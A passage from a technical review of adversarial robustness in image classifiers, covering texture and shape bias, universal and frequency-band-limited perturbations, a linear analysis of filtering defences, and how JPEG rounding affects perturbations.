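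Newer models also show the texture bias on the original test. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) put the typical shape bias of neural networks at 20% to 40%, whatever their architecture, training data or training objective. They also used a different test, in which the parts of a scene are arranged to form a large abstract shape. A standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of images and ViT-L, a large vision transformer, in 17.1%. Three vision-language models did little better, even when prompted to look for the shape: Llama-4-Scout scored 12.5%, GPT-4o 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so these scores may not hold for current ones. Using language in training may reduce the bias. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guidance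 from text moved vision models markedly towards shape on a cue-conflict set made from TinyImageNet.

All these tests use artificial images, but Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for texture bias in ordinary photographs. They gave a classifier pictures of 56 kinds of texture and recorded which objects it predicted for each. They then compared the classifier's output for a photograph with its typical output for each texture, and assigned the photograph the texture that matched best. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the dominant texture for their class and photographs with other textures. Over 90% of "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that models confidently get wrong, had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class.

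These figures are partly circular, because the method infers a photograph's texture from the classifier's own output. If a classifier mistakes a lizard for a honeycomb, its output for that photograph will resemble its output for honeycomb textures, so the method will tend to assign the lizard a honeycomb texture whether or not it has one. Hoak and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement. Ten graduate students, choosing among four textures per photograph, agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The labels clearly reflect something visible, but not reliably enough to support the 90% figure. Natural adversarial examples also contain no optimized perturbation, so they are not evidence about how PGD works.

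### Texture bias and frequency

Texture bias does not necessarily mean that a model depends on high frequencies, because a coarse texture, such as a giraffe's patches, has much of its energy at low frequencies. Measurements of trained models also show that the two can differ. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they had been trained. They measured each network's shape bias and the share of its accuracy that it kept on low-pass-filtered images. These measures were correlated (a rank correlation of 0.66), but there were clear exceptions. The network trained only on stylized images had a much higher shape bias than the standard network (81% versus 21%) but kept less of its accuracy under the filters (56% versus 63%).

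In the original experiment, Geirhos and colleagues similarly found that blur was the only distortion that harmed the network trained on stylized images more than the standard one. They suggest that the paintings used to stylize the images added too much high-frequency content.

Lu and colleagues trained networks on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved during training, roughly as a child's vision does. Gradually reducing the blur raised shape bias only from 34% to 41%, whereas gradually improving contrast sensitivity raised it to 73%. So removing high frequencies, in training or with a filter, does not reliably turn a texture-biased model into a shape-biased one.

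### Universal perturbations

PGD normally fits a perturbation to one image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a model err on most of the images it is added to. An attacker can find one by modifying PGD to raise the total loss over a batch of images. Because the pattern has to work on images of many different objects, it shows what the model itself is sensitive to more directly than a perturbation fitted to one image does.

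Deng and Karam (2020), in *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition*, computed universal perturbations for networks that classify textures, such as materials and types of ground. They trained four architectures on each of six datasets and attacked all 24 networks with five methods, using an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. They measured the fooling rate, which is the share of predictions that the perturbation changes. The best combination of attack and network reached between 81.5% and 94.8%, depending on the dataset. The average over the four networks is a fairer summary, and for the best attack it was 76.4% on the dataset of outdoor ground and 94.4% on the largest dataset of materials.

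The patterns contained flat regions of colour, sharp lines and dense textures, which Deng and Karam class as low-, middle- and high-frequency components. Most of the patterns looked like dense textures, and those for outdoor ground also had coloured spots and strips.

The flat colour regions were not essential. *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (Deng and Karam, 2020) replaced the limit on pixel changes with a separate limit for each of the 64 DCT bands. On five of the six datasets, the attack allowed almost no change in the lowest-frequency bands, except with one network. Average fooling rates on those five datasets still ranged from 79% to 94%, and the perturbations were harder to see.

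A texture classifier has little besides texture to use, so a pattern that fools it must interfere with how it recognizes textures. Perturbations against object classifiers may or may not work the same way, and their appearance isn't enough to tell. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so we would expect a universal attack on it to produce a repeating pattern, whether or not the network treats that pattern as a texture. In an extreme case, Tsuzuku and Sato fooled such networks with single waves, which repeat perfectly but don't look like any natural material.

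### Textures as attacks

Attacks in which the attacker picks a texture instead of optimizing every pixel provide more direct evidence. Style transfer is the crudest of these. ResNet-50 classified a picture of a cat as an elephant when the cat was given the texture of elephant skin, and an attacker could aim for a different wrong answer by choosing a different skin. Changing the texture can therefore be enough to change the output. But the elephant skin is plainly visible and the change far exceeds the usual limits on perturbation size, so the result does not extend to perturbations of a few brightness steps.

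Procedural noise, a texture that a short formula generates from a few parameters, can stay within a small budget. Computer artists use the best-known kind, Perlin noise, to draw clouds and marble. Procedural noise suits an attacker who can only submit images and see the model's outputs, because searching over a handful of parameters, such as the scale of the pattern, takes far fewer queries than searching over all 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, cite their own earlier attacks with procedural noise as evidence that universal patterns make query-only attacks efficient.

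An attacker who sets only a few parameters of Perlin noise cannot fit it to the exact pixels of an image, so when the attack works, the general pattern of the noise must be responsible. The pattern might still work because of its frequencies rather than its texture, since Perlin noise at a given scale has most of its energy in a limited band. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing Perlin noise with shapeless noise that has the same spectrum.

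### Shape bias in adversarially trained networks

The main link between texture and robustness is that adversarially trained networks rely less on texture and more on shape than standard ones. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen compared standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and found an average shape bias of 25% for the standard networks and 67% for the adversarially trained ones. They also tested ResNet-50 on images cut into squares and shuffled, which destroys shape but keeps local texture. The standard network still recognized 58% of these images, and the adversarially trained one 34%. On silhouettes, which have shape but no texture, the standard network recognized 4% and the adversarially trained one 22%.

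This is a correlation, as is most of the evidence that connects texture with attacks. Relying on shape might make a network robust, or adversarial training might cause both the robustness and the reliance on shape. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen also examined the networks' filters and neurons, and their findings fit the second explanation better. The first-layer filters of the adversarially trained AlexNet were smoother and blocked random pixel noise that passed through the standard network's filters. Individual neurons in the adversarially trained networks were not strongly biased towards either shape or texture, and more of them detected simple features, such as textures and colours, instead of objects. A network whose filters block fine detail may prefer shape simply because less of the fine texture gets through.

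### Shape bias from other kinds of training

If shape bias itself protected models, raising it by other means should protect them too. Gavrikov and Keuper attacked 48 networks with 40 steps of PGD at a very small ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255. The networks all have the same architecture, so they can be compared. The table shows seven of the networks.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
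|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Stylized images only | 81% | 60.2% | 12.3% |
| Updated recipe from the library torchvision | 17% | 80.3% | 39.9% |
| Noisy images | 51% | 67.2% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.05 | 24% | 75.6% | 46.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% | 52.6% |

The network trained on stylized images had the strongest shape bias in the table and the lowest accuracy under attack. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap with the standard network, because it kept 20% of its clean accuracy under PGD while the standard network kept 24%. The network trained adversarially at 8/255 had a similar shape bias to the stylized-image network but was more than four times as accurate under attack.

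Robustness can also rise with almost no change in shape bias. The weakest adversarial training in the table, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, raised accuracy under PGD from 18.4% to 46.9% but shape bias by only three points. The updated torchvision recipe more than doubled accuracy under attack while shape bias fell. Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between shape bias and accuracy under PGD among the networks without adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained ones, accuracy under attack peaked at a shape bias of around 50%.

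The attack was not strong. Gavrikov and Keuper list a step size of 2/255, four times the budget, so every step pushes each pixel value to one of its two limits and PGD never tests the values in between. A finer search would probably lower all the accuracies, perhaps some more than others. But it would not make the stylized network look more robust, because a stronger attack can only reduce its 12.3% accuracy.

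Universal perturbations give similar results. Co and colleagues computed one, with a budget of 10/255, for each of four ResNet-50 networks from Geirhos and colleagues. Under its own perturbation, the standard network misclassified 92.5% of images, and the network trained on stylized images misclassified 92.4%. The perturbations transferred less well between the two networks. Under the standard network's perturbation, the stylized network's error rate was 48.3%, compared with about 40% on clean images. Co and colleagues conclude that stylized training changes which features a model is vulnerable to, without making it less vulnerable.

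They also averaged the outputs of three of the networks. This combination had 76.0% accuracy on clean images and 20.4% under the worst pattern, compared with about 8% for each network alone. But they had computed the patterns for single networks, and an adaptive attacker would compute one for the combination.

Another method suppresses texture inside the network. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, compare each patch of the input with its neighbours during training. A patch that resembles its surroundings is probably texture or flat colour, so the method is more likely to switch off the neurons that respond to it. Neurons that respond to edges and corners mostly stay on, because those patches differ from their surroundings. After a final round of training without this step, the network depends more on shape. When images were cut into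 16 squares and the squares were shuffled, it kept 80% of its accuracy, while an ordinary network kept 93%.

On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 55.3% to 59.4% at a budget of 1/255 and from 8.0% to 12.4% at 2/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, the two networks' accuracies were only 0.01% and 0.03%. Adversarial training alone reached 42.1% at that budget, and combining the two methods reached 43.2%.

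Some results do favour shape. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylized images resisted PGD better than one trained on ordinary images alone. Gavrikov and Keuper also found a gain, but a small one (22.5% for the mixed training against 18.4% for the standard network), and training on stylized images alone lowered the figure. The mixture may have helped by making the training data more varied. For non-adversarial distortions, *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that more shape bias usually came with better accuracy on changed styles and worse accuracy on noisy images.

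Lu and colleagues' networks, with shape biases of up to 94%, also resisted adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks. Their training changes the blur and contrast of the input images as well as how much the network relies on shape, so any of these could explain the improvement. In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) gave classifiers a map of the edges in each image as an extra input and reports better resistance to several attacks, including adaptive ones. Borji also trained these classifiers adversarially, so the edge maps cannot account for all of their robustness.

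## What a filter can remove: a linear calculation and attacks confined to one frequency band

Making a model rely more on shape gave it little protection, so any argument for blur and compression has to be based on their effect on the perturbation itself. A filter removes the part of a perturbation outside the frequencies it keeps. How much this weakens the attack depends on whether the attacker knows about the filter, and for a linear model the difference can be calculated exactly.

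### A linear score behind a filter

Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by its own fixed weight and adds the results to get a score, $s(x) = w \cdot x$. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog", and the margin is the score's distance from zero. An attacker may add any perturbation δ with an ℓ2 length of at most ε, which changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. The most damaging δ points along $w$ or directly against it, and moves the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$.

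The defender now puts a filter $P$ in front of the model. It keeps one band of frequencies and sets all the others to zero. The weights form an array the size of the image, so they have a spectrum too, and the filter splits them into a part inside the band, $Pw$, and a part outside it. Since the model receives only $P\delta$, the score changes by $w \cdot P\delta$, which equals $Pw \cdot \delta$. Let

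$$r = \frac{\|Pw\|^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

be the share of the weights' energy inside the band. An unaware attacker still points δ along $w$, and an adaptive attacker points it along $Pw$. The changes in the score are

$$\Delta_{\text{unaware}} = \varepsilon\,\frac{\|Pw\|^2}{\|w\|} = r\,\varepsilon\|w\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{\text{adaptive}} = \varepsilon\,\|Pw\| = \sqrt{r}\,\varepsilon\|w\|$$

The filter shortens the unaware attacker's perturbation to √r of its original length, and what remains acts on weights that are also only √r as long as before. The adaptive attacker puts the whole perturbation inside the band the filter keeps, so only the second reduction applies.

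If an attack moves the score by 10 without a filter, the filter has r = 0.25, and the image has a margin of 3 after filtering, then the unaware attack moves the score by 2.5 and fails. The adaptive attack moves it by 5 and succeeds. Someone who tested only the unaware attack would wrongly conclude that the filter works.

Stricter filters widen the gap. With r = 0.01, the unaware attack moves the score by 0.1 and the adaptive attack moves it by 1, ten times as much.

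In this model the unaware attacker's perturbation is a scaled copy of $w$, so its spectrum gives r directly. *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) reports that, on 5,000 images, the energy of PGD perturbations was spread almost evenly over frequencies, while that of the images was concentrated at low ones. This difference was the main motivation for the paper's defence, which suppresses high frequencies. If the perturbation's spectrum is even, r is the share of frequencies that the filter keeps, so a filter that keeps the central 16-by-16 square of a CIFAR-10 spectrum has r = 0.25. By this measurement, such a filter would weaken an unaware attack fourfold, but an adaptive attack only twofold.

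### The cost to the image

The filter also removes part of the signal. On a clean image the score changes from $w \cdot x$ to $w \cdot Px$, and the margin usually changes too. Suppose the margin in the example was 4 before filtering and 3 after. An attacker needed 40% of the budget to reverse the decision without the filter (4 out of 10), and an adaptive attacker needs 60% with it (3 out of 5), so the filter helps a little. If the filter had cut the margin to 1.5, the adaptive attacker would need only 30%, and the model would be easier to fool than without the filter. In general, a filter helps against an adaptive attacker only if it preserves more than $\sqrt{r}$ of the margin.

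Filtering images lowers a real network's accuracy in large part because the network was not trained on filtered images. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, applied low-pass filters to 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs. A filter with a radius of 65 cycles per image, which keeps about a quarter of the waves, lowered a standard network's accuracy from 73.2% to 63.1%, but a network retrained on the filtered images reached 72.1%. With a radius of 15, the standard network scored 11.4% and the retrained one 58.6%.

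The accuracy lost by filtering also depends on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted DCT frequencies, then tested them on ordinary images. They divided the 64 frequencies into four bands and trained a network for each band at each of nine deletion rates, or 36 networks per dataset. Deleting 90% of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest band made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. These losses also include the effect of the mismatch between training and test images. Because the experiment involved no attacks, it shows where useful information lies, and so how much accuracy a filter would lose, but not where perturbations do their damage.

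### The calculation for ℓ∞ budgets

Most experiments limit the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the perturbation. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) analyses this case. Without a defence, the best attack changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This moves the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With a filter in place, the unaware attacker uses the same signs and moves the score by $\varepsilon\,|\operatorname{sign}(w) \cdot Pw|$. The adaptive attacker uses the signs of the filtered weights, $Pw$, and moves it by $\varepsilon\|Pw\|_1$.

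If the weights are random and normally distributed, and the filter keeps a band of waves that each extend across the whole image, these expressions are about r and √r times the original effect, as in the ℓ2 case. Filtering reduces the typical weight to √r of its original size, and the adaptive attacker can still use the full ε at every pixel.

Marzi and colleagues improve on this with a defence that writes the image as a sum of N wavelets, small wave-like patterns that each cover part of the image, and keeps the K largest coefficients. For random weights, they prove that this reduces the effect of an attack designed without knowledge of the defence to about K/N of its original size. The bound for an adaptive attack is the same apart from factors that grow slowly, like powers of log N. The improvement over the square root comes from the wavelets being local. An ℓ∞ attacker who knows which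 wavelets survive cannot shift perturbation from other pixels to the ones they cover, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. The proof requires small, localized patterns, so it does not apply to the cosines and waves of a frequency filter.

They tested the idea on handwritten digits with a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.25, an eighth of that range. Without the defence, the attack reduced accuracy from 98.20% to zero. When the defence kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients and the classifier had trained on the simplified images, accuracy was 97.31% against an attacker unaware of the defence and 94.62% against one who adapted to it, which is twice as many errors. Digits suit this defence unusually well because a few strokes on an empty background need far fewer wavelets than, for example,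 a photograph of a dog in long grass.

### What the linear model leaves out

A deep network responds almost linearly to small changes in its input, even though it is nonlinear overall. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) explains why. Convolutions and averages are linear. The most common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, acts as a switch that passes positive values and blocks negative ones. Max pooling is also a switch, passing on only the largest of several values. As long as no switch changes, the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w(x)$ that depend on the image. A small perturbation flips few of the switches, so the weights barely change.

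A filter may change the image far more than the perturbation does, and so flip many more switches. The unaware attacker computes gradients for the weights $w(x)$, while the network that receives the filtered image uses $w(Px)$. If these weights differ, the unaware attack may keep less than a fraction $r$ of its original effect, for reasons unrelated to the perturbation's spectrum. An adaptive attacker avoids this mismatch by computing the gradient at the filtered image.

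The model also assumes one score and one pair of classes. An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong classes for each image, and an attacker can aim for whichever is closest after filtering. Many transformations are also not filters in this strict sense. JPEG, for example, rounds its coefficients, so an adaptive attacker has no useful gradient without some approximation. The factors r and √r are best read as explaining why the two kinds of attacker differ, not as forecasts of accuracy.

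### Low-frequency attacks on the NeurIPS 2017 defences

An experimenter can also leave the image unfiltered and confine the attack to one frequency band. For a linear score, an attacker restricted to the band that $P$ keeps can move the unfiltered score by $\varepsilon\|Pw\|$, the same amount as an adaptive attacker can through the filter. Band-limited attacks on undefended models are therefore a rough guide to what an informed attacker could do against a filter that passes only that band.

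By 2019 several groups had reported good results with low-frequency attacks. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether the low frequencies were responsible, or whether any restriction would help by giving the attacker fewer values to search over. They took the DCT of the perturbation over the whole 299-by-299 image and set all but n × n components to zero. One mask kept the lowest frequencies, one the middle, one the highest and one a random selection, with the same number of components in each for a given n. They varied n from 256 (73% of the components) down to 32 (1.1%) and used n = 128 (18.3%) for the main comparisons. The attacker computed gradients through the mask, so the optimization accounted for the restriction.

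Sharma and colleagues used a version of PGD with momentum, which combines each gradient with earlier ones. They ran it for one or ten steps on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. Their targets were the four best defences from a competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, each of which put a preprocessor in front of a group of classifiers. They attached each preprocessor to the strongest adversarially trained network then available for ImageNet.

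Low-frequency attacks succeeded more often than the middle, high and random ones in every setting, so their advantage did not come from a smaller search space. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave the same trends as the low-frequency mask. When the attackers had the network but did not know about the preprocessor, the low-frequency attack also succeeded far more often than the unrestricted one. It succeeded as often against the competition's winner, a trained denoiser, as against the network with no preprocessor.

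The table shows success rates in percent for ten-step transfer attacks. The attacker had no access to the target network or its preprocessor and used a group of three other networks instead. "Low" means the attack used only the lowest 18.3% of frequency components.

| Target | From standard networks, unrestricted | From standard networks, low | From adversarially trained networks, unrestricted | From adversarially trained networks, low |
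|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 70 | 65 | 19 | 62 |
| Adversarially trained network | 18 | 46 | 13 | 60 |
| The same, with trained denoiser | 21 | 48 | 5.8 | 60 |
| The same, with random resizing and padding | 20 | 43 | 13 | 55 |
| The same, with shear, shift, zoom and rotation | 20 | 46 | 16 | 54 |
| The same, with median smoothing | 24 | 43 | 18 | 59 |

In the last two columns, the denoiser cut the unrestricted attack's success rate from 13% to 5.8% but left the low-frequency attack's at 60%. None of these attackers optimized through a preprocessor. Avoiding the frequencies that a denoiser is likely to remove was enough to keep the low-frequency attack effective. A fully adaptive attack could do at least as well.

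With full access to the standard network, however, the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one, and it transferred slightly less well between standard networks (65% compared with 70%). Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences reduced vulnerability mainly outside the low frequencies, and that their apparent robustness depended on attackers using high-frequency perturbations.

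However, the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, because ten steps of the unrestricted attack consistently succeeded when the attacker had full access to it. The low-frequency attack therefore exposed a defence that had looked strong mostly against transferred attacks and attacks designed without knowledge of it.

At 16/255, people could also see the low-frequency perturbations whenever the mask kept 18.3% of the components or fewer, though the object in the picture remained recognizable. Deng and Karam likewise say in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) that people easily notice low-frequency perturbations, even when the norm is small. Maiya and colleagues disagree, at least for larger images, and show low-frequency perturbations of ImageNet photographs that they describe as imperceptible. Their usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, a quarter of the competition's,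 which may explain the disagreement.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that if only imperceptible perturbations matter, a model that relied on low frequencies might resist attacks without adversarial training, because low-frequency perturbations are visible. Later results count against this. Huang and colleagues trained networks on low-pass-filtered images, and these had almost no accuracy under PGD at 8/255. A network trained by Zhang, Luo and colleagues reached 72.1% accuracy on low-pass-filtered ImageNet images but fell to 0.3% when the attacker used the frequencies the network had trained on.

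The result did not carry over to CIFAR-10, where restricting the attack to low frequencies only weakened it. Sharma and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with full access, ten steps and a budget of 8/255. The success rate was 54.6% with all frequencies, 46.4% with the lowest quarter of the components and 26.5% with the lowest 1.6%. The network mislabels 12.9% of images even without an attack. Sharma and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks to the small images, which lack a rich range of frequencies. The difference in training methods could matter as much, because the CIFAR-10 network had trained against PGD and was much harder to fool with full access. Still, a quarter of the components preserved most of the attack's success, so a low-pass filter in front of this network would do little to hinder an attacker who knew about it.

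### Attacks on single frequencies and narrow bands

Maiya and colleagues divided the spectrum more finely. In each step of PGD they took the DCT of the gradient, kept only the chosen frequencies with a mask $M$, and transformed the result back:

$$\delta_f = \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(D^{-1}(D(\nabla_x L) \odot M)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the DCT, $D^{-1}$ is its inverse, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. They attacked networks at each of the 64 frequencies separately and recorded the remaining accuracy.

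On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did the most damage to the standard network, and low-frequency attacks did the most damage to the adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the pattern was similar for both kinds of training, and adversarial training raised accuracy at every frequency. The trends stayed the same when Maiya and colleagues attacked 16 wider bands with a version of AutoAttack. According to a poster for the published version, *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* (2023), higher-frequency attacks were more damaging only for the standard CIFAR-10 network. These results are stronger evidence than the same researchers' gradient spectra because they measure the damage directly.

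The ℓ∞ versions of these attacks apply the mask before the sign step, so the sign step adds some high-frequency energy to a "low-frequency" perturbation. Maiya and colleagues kept the sign step for compatibility with AutoAttack. Their ℓ2 attacks have no sign step and stay strictly inside the band. Sharma and colleagues also apply the mask to the final perturbation, which removes the frequencies outside the band. Zhang, Luo and colleagues built a variant without the sign step or the limit on each pixel, and fixed the average size of each step instead.

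Zhang, Luo and colleagues used the ordinary variant, which leaks, to attack a standard ImageNet network in bands 15 cycles wide. They also trained a separate network on each band, using photographs filtered to keep only that band. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Band (cycles per image) | Standard network, attacked in the band (73.2 without attack) | Network trained on the band, no attack | Network trained on the band, attacked in the band |
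|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 17.5 | 58.6 | 0.3 |
| 15–30 | 4.8 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| 30–45 | 5.2 | 59.8 | 0.0 |
| 45–60 | 5.1 | 59.5 | 0.0 |
| 60–75 | 3.6 | 58.7 | 0.0 |
| 75–90 | 3.0 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| 90–105 | 3.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| 105–120 | 6.8 | 52.8 | 0.0 |

Attacks confined to any one band were enough to ruin the standard network's accuracy. The second column of figures may explain why, since it shows that a network can learn to classify more than half of ImageNet correctly from any one of these bands, including some in which people can barely recognize anything. If every band carries information about the class, training can lead a network to respond to all of them, and an attacker can use any of them.

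The small number of waves in the 0–15 band may help explain the 17.5% in the first row, which seems to support Zhang, Luo and colleagues' conclusion that low-frequency features are more robust. The bands are rings of equal width, so the innermost has only about 700 of the image's roughly 50,000 waves, a third as many as the 15–30 band. An attacker confined to it has fewer directions to choose from. Sharma and colleagues used masks that keep equal numbers of components, and with those masks the low frequencies gave the strongest of the restricted attacks.

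### Adversarial training against one band

Sharma and colleagues did not establish why adversarially trained networks were weak at low frequencies. Low-frequency perturbations might be inherently hard to resist, or adversarial training might rarely generate them. Maiya and colleagues provided evidence by training networks on perturbations from one frequency band and attacking them in the others. They first used four bands, then single frequencies, which required 64 networks per dataset.

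Networks generally resisted attacks at the frequency they had trained against, and this was true of low frequencies on all the datasets. So low-frequency robustness can be learned, which favours the second explanation. Yin and colleagues had reported that training on low-frequency noise did not help against low-frequency noise, but they used random noise, while Maiya and colleagues used optimized perturbations.

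Networks trained against middle- or high-frequency perturbations also withstood attacks over a fairly broad range of frequencies, while those trained against low-frequency perturbations gained less protection at other frequencies. This difference makes it risky for developers to choose which perturbations to train on from an attack's spectrum.

In a further experiment, Maiya and colleagues mixed the two halves of the spectrum in varying proportions during training:

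$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{low}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{high}})$$

Maiya and colleagues trained ten networks with different values of λ, the weight of the low-frequency half. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a larger λ raised accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, robustness first rose with λ and then fell steeply, because a large λ puts little weight on the high frequencies, where standard CIFAR-10 networks are most vulnerable. ImageNet robustness also dropped sharply at λ = 0.9, which they attribute to neglecting frequencies just above the middle of the range.

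### Filtering a finished perturbation

A third design runs the attack unchanged, filters the finished perturbation and adds what remains to the clean image. Huang and colleagues used this design to compare the harm done by the perturbation's lower and higher frequencies. The image itself is not filtered, so any lost accuracy comes from the perturbation and not from blur.

They also varied the width of the filter. For standard networks on all three datasets, accuracy fell almost to zero as the filter widened, whether it started from the low or the high frequencies. For adversarially trained networks, the harm on the CIFAR datasets was mainly at low frequencies, but on TinyImageNet the high frequencies of the perturbation also did a little damage.

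The experiment in which Chen and colleagues swapped frequencies between clean and attacked images is the same test in another form. Combining the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the original gives

$$P(x+\delta) + (x - Px) = x + P\delta$$

which is the clean image plus the low-pass-filtered perturbation. Both groups found the higher frequencies more harmful to standard networks on CIFAR-10. They worked independently and used filters of different shapes (a square and a circle), so the agreement adds some confidence.

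The linear model explains why either part of a perturbation can be enough by itself. If the full perturbation moves the score by 10 and the margin is 3, a part that contributes 4 succeeds, and so does the remaining part, which contributes 6. PGD at the usual budgets moves the score of a standard network far past the margin, so a filter has to remove most of the effect before accuracy recovers at all. The result therefore depends heavily on the budget.

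This design understates what an attacker could do within a band. For a linear score, the part of a finished perturbation inside the band has r times the original effect, while an attacker who targets the band from the start achieves √r times that effect. In the example with r = 0.25, the score moves by 2.5 in the first case and 5 in the second. A band-limited attack therefore measures the harm possible within the band, whereas filtering a finished perturbation measures only the harm that remains when the attacker is unaware of the filter.

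### Sufficient and necessary frequencies

A measured spectrum shows how PGD distributes a perturbation's energy across frequencies, but not whether the attack's success depends on that distribution. Some of the energy may be a by-product, like the high frequencies that the sign step adds. To test whether frequency content causes an attack to succeed, an experimenter has to change that content and keep the images, network and perturbation budget the same.

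Confining an attack to one frequency band tests whether that band is sufficient for the attack to succeed. Every band was sufficient against the standard ImageNet network used by Zhang, Luo and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues used random masks as a control, which a spectrum cannot provide. The masks kept the number of frequency components constant, so the advantage of the low-frequency attacks must have come from which frequencies the attacker used.

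It is harder to test whether an attack needs a particular band, because the band must be removed from everything the network receives. Maiya and colleagues considered this impossible for low frequencies, and they are largely right for a standard network. In experiments by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, an ImageNet network's accuracy dropped to 19.9% without the frequencies below 15 cycles per image. Retraining the network without the band makes the test possible, and attacks turned out to need neither the lowest nor the highest frequencies. A network trained without the frequencies below 15 reached 71.5% accuracy, but an attack on the frequencies it still used reduced this to 0.0%. The network trained only on frequencies below 65 was just as easy to attack.

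*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that an efficient perturbation has to exploit a wide part of the spectrum, which seems to conflict with this. In its experiments, perturbations computed on networks trained on low-pass or high-pass images transferred less well to a regular network as the filters became stricter. But a network trained with a stricter filter also resembles the regular one less, and this alone would weaken transfer. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues attacked the standard network directly, a narrow band was enough. An attacker with the target's gradients can therefore do without a wide spectrum, though it may help one who has to guess what the target responds to.

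## Trials of fixed image transformations against unaware attackers

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers tested many ordinary image-processing operations as defences, mostly against unaware attackers. Several of these operations stopped a large share of such attacks. The trials are weaker evidence of why the operations worked, because each could have succeeded by removing the perturbation, moving it out of place, or disturbing it in some other way.

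Most of the trials used four attacks: single-step FGSM, iterative FGSM (like PGD without the random start), DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. The last two look for the smallest change that works, so they usually stop just after the network makes a mistake.

### How each transformation changes a perturbation

JPEG converts the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually stores the colour at a lower resolution. It then takes the DCT of each 8-by-8 block, divides every coefficient by a step size from a table, and rounds the result to a whole number. Decompression multiplies these numbers by the same step sizes.

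Suppose the step is 16 and a clean image has a coefficient of 50. Since 50/16 is about 3.1, JPEG stores 3, and the decompressed coefficient is 48. If an attacker raises the coefficient by 3, to 53, it still comes out as 48, so JPEG erases the perturbation. If the attacker raises it by 7, to 57, the quotient is about 3.6, so JPEG stores 4 and the coefficient comes out as 64, which is 16 more than the clean image's 48.

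Rounding can leave a perturbation just as strong on average. If the rounding step is 16 and clean coefficients are equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, a perturbation of +3 crosses a boundary in 3 cases out of 16. Each crossing changes the rounded value by 16, so the average change is still 3. Rounding helps more near zero, because every coefficient between −8 and 8 becomes zero. If the clean value is 1, for example, JPEG erases any perturbation between −9 and +7. JPEG removes perturbations most reliably at high frequencies, because most high-frequency coefficients of a photograph are close to zero and JPEG generally uses larger steps for them.

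Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Distillation*, calculated how large the step must be to erase every perturbation within a budget. If no pixel in a block changes by more than ε, no coefficient changes by more than 8ε. A step above 16ε is therefore enough, provided the clean coefficients are already exact multiples of the step. To ensure this, they proposed a "two-pass" defence in which the camera compresses the image before the attacker receives it, and the defender later repeats the same rounding. The guarantee covers only small budgets. At 8/255 the step would have to exceed 128, while the largest brightness step in JPEG's standard table at quality 50 is 121.

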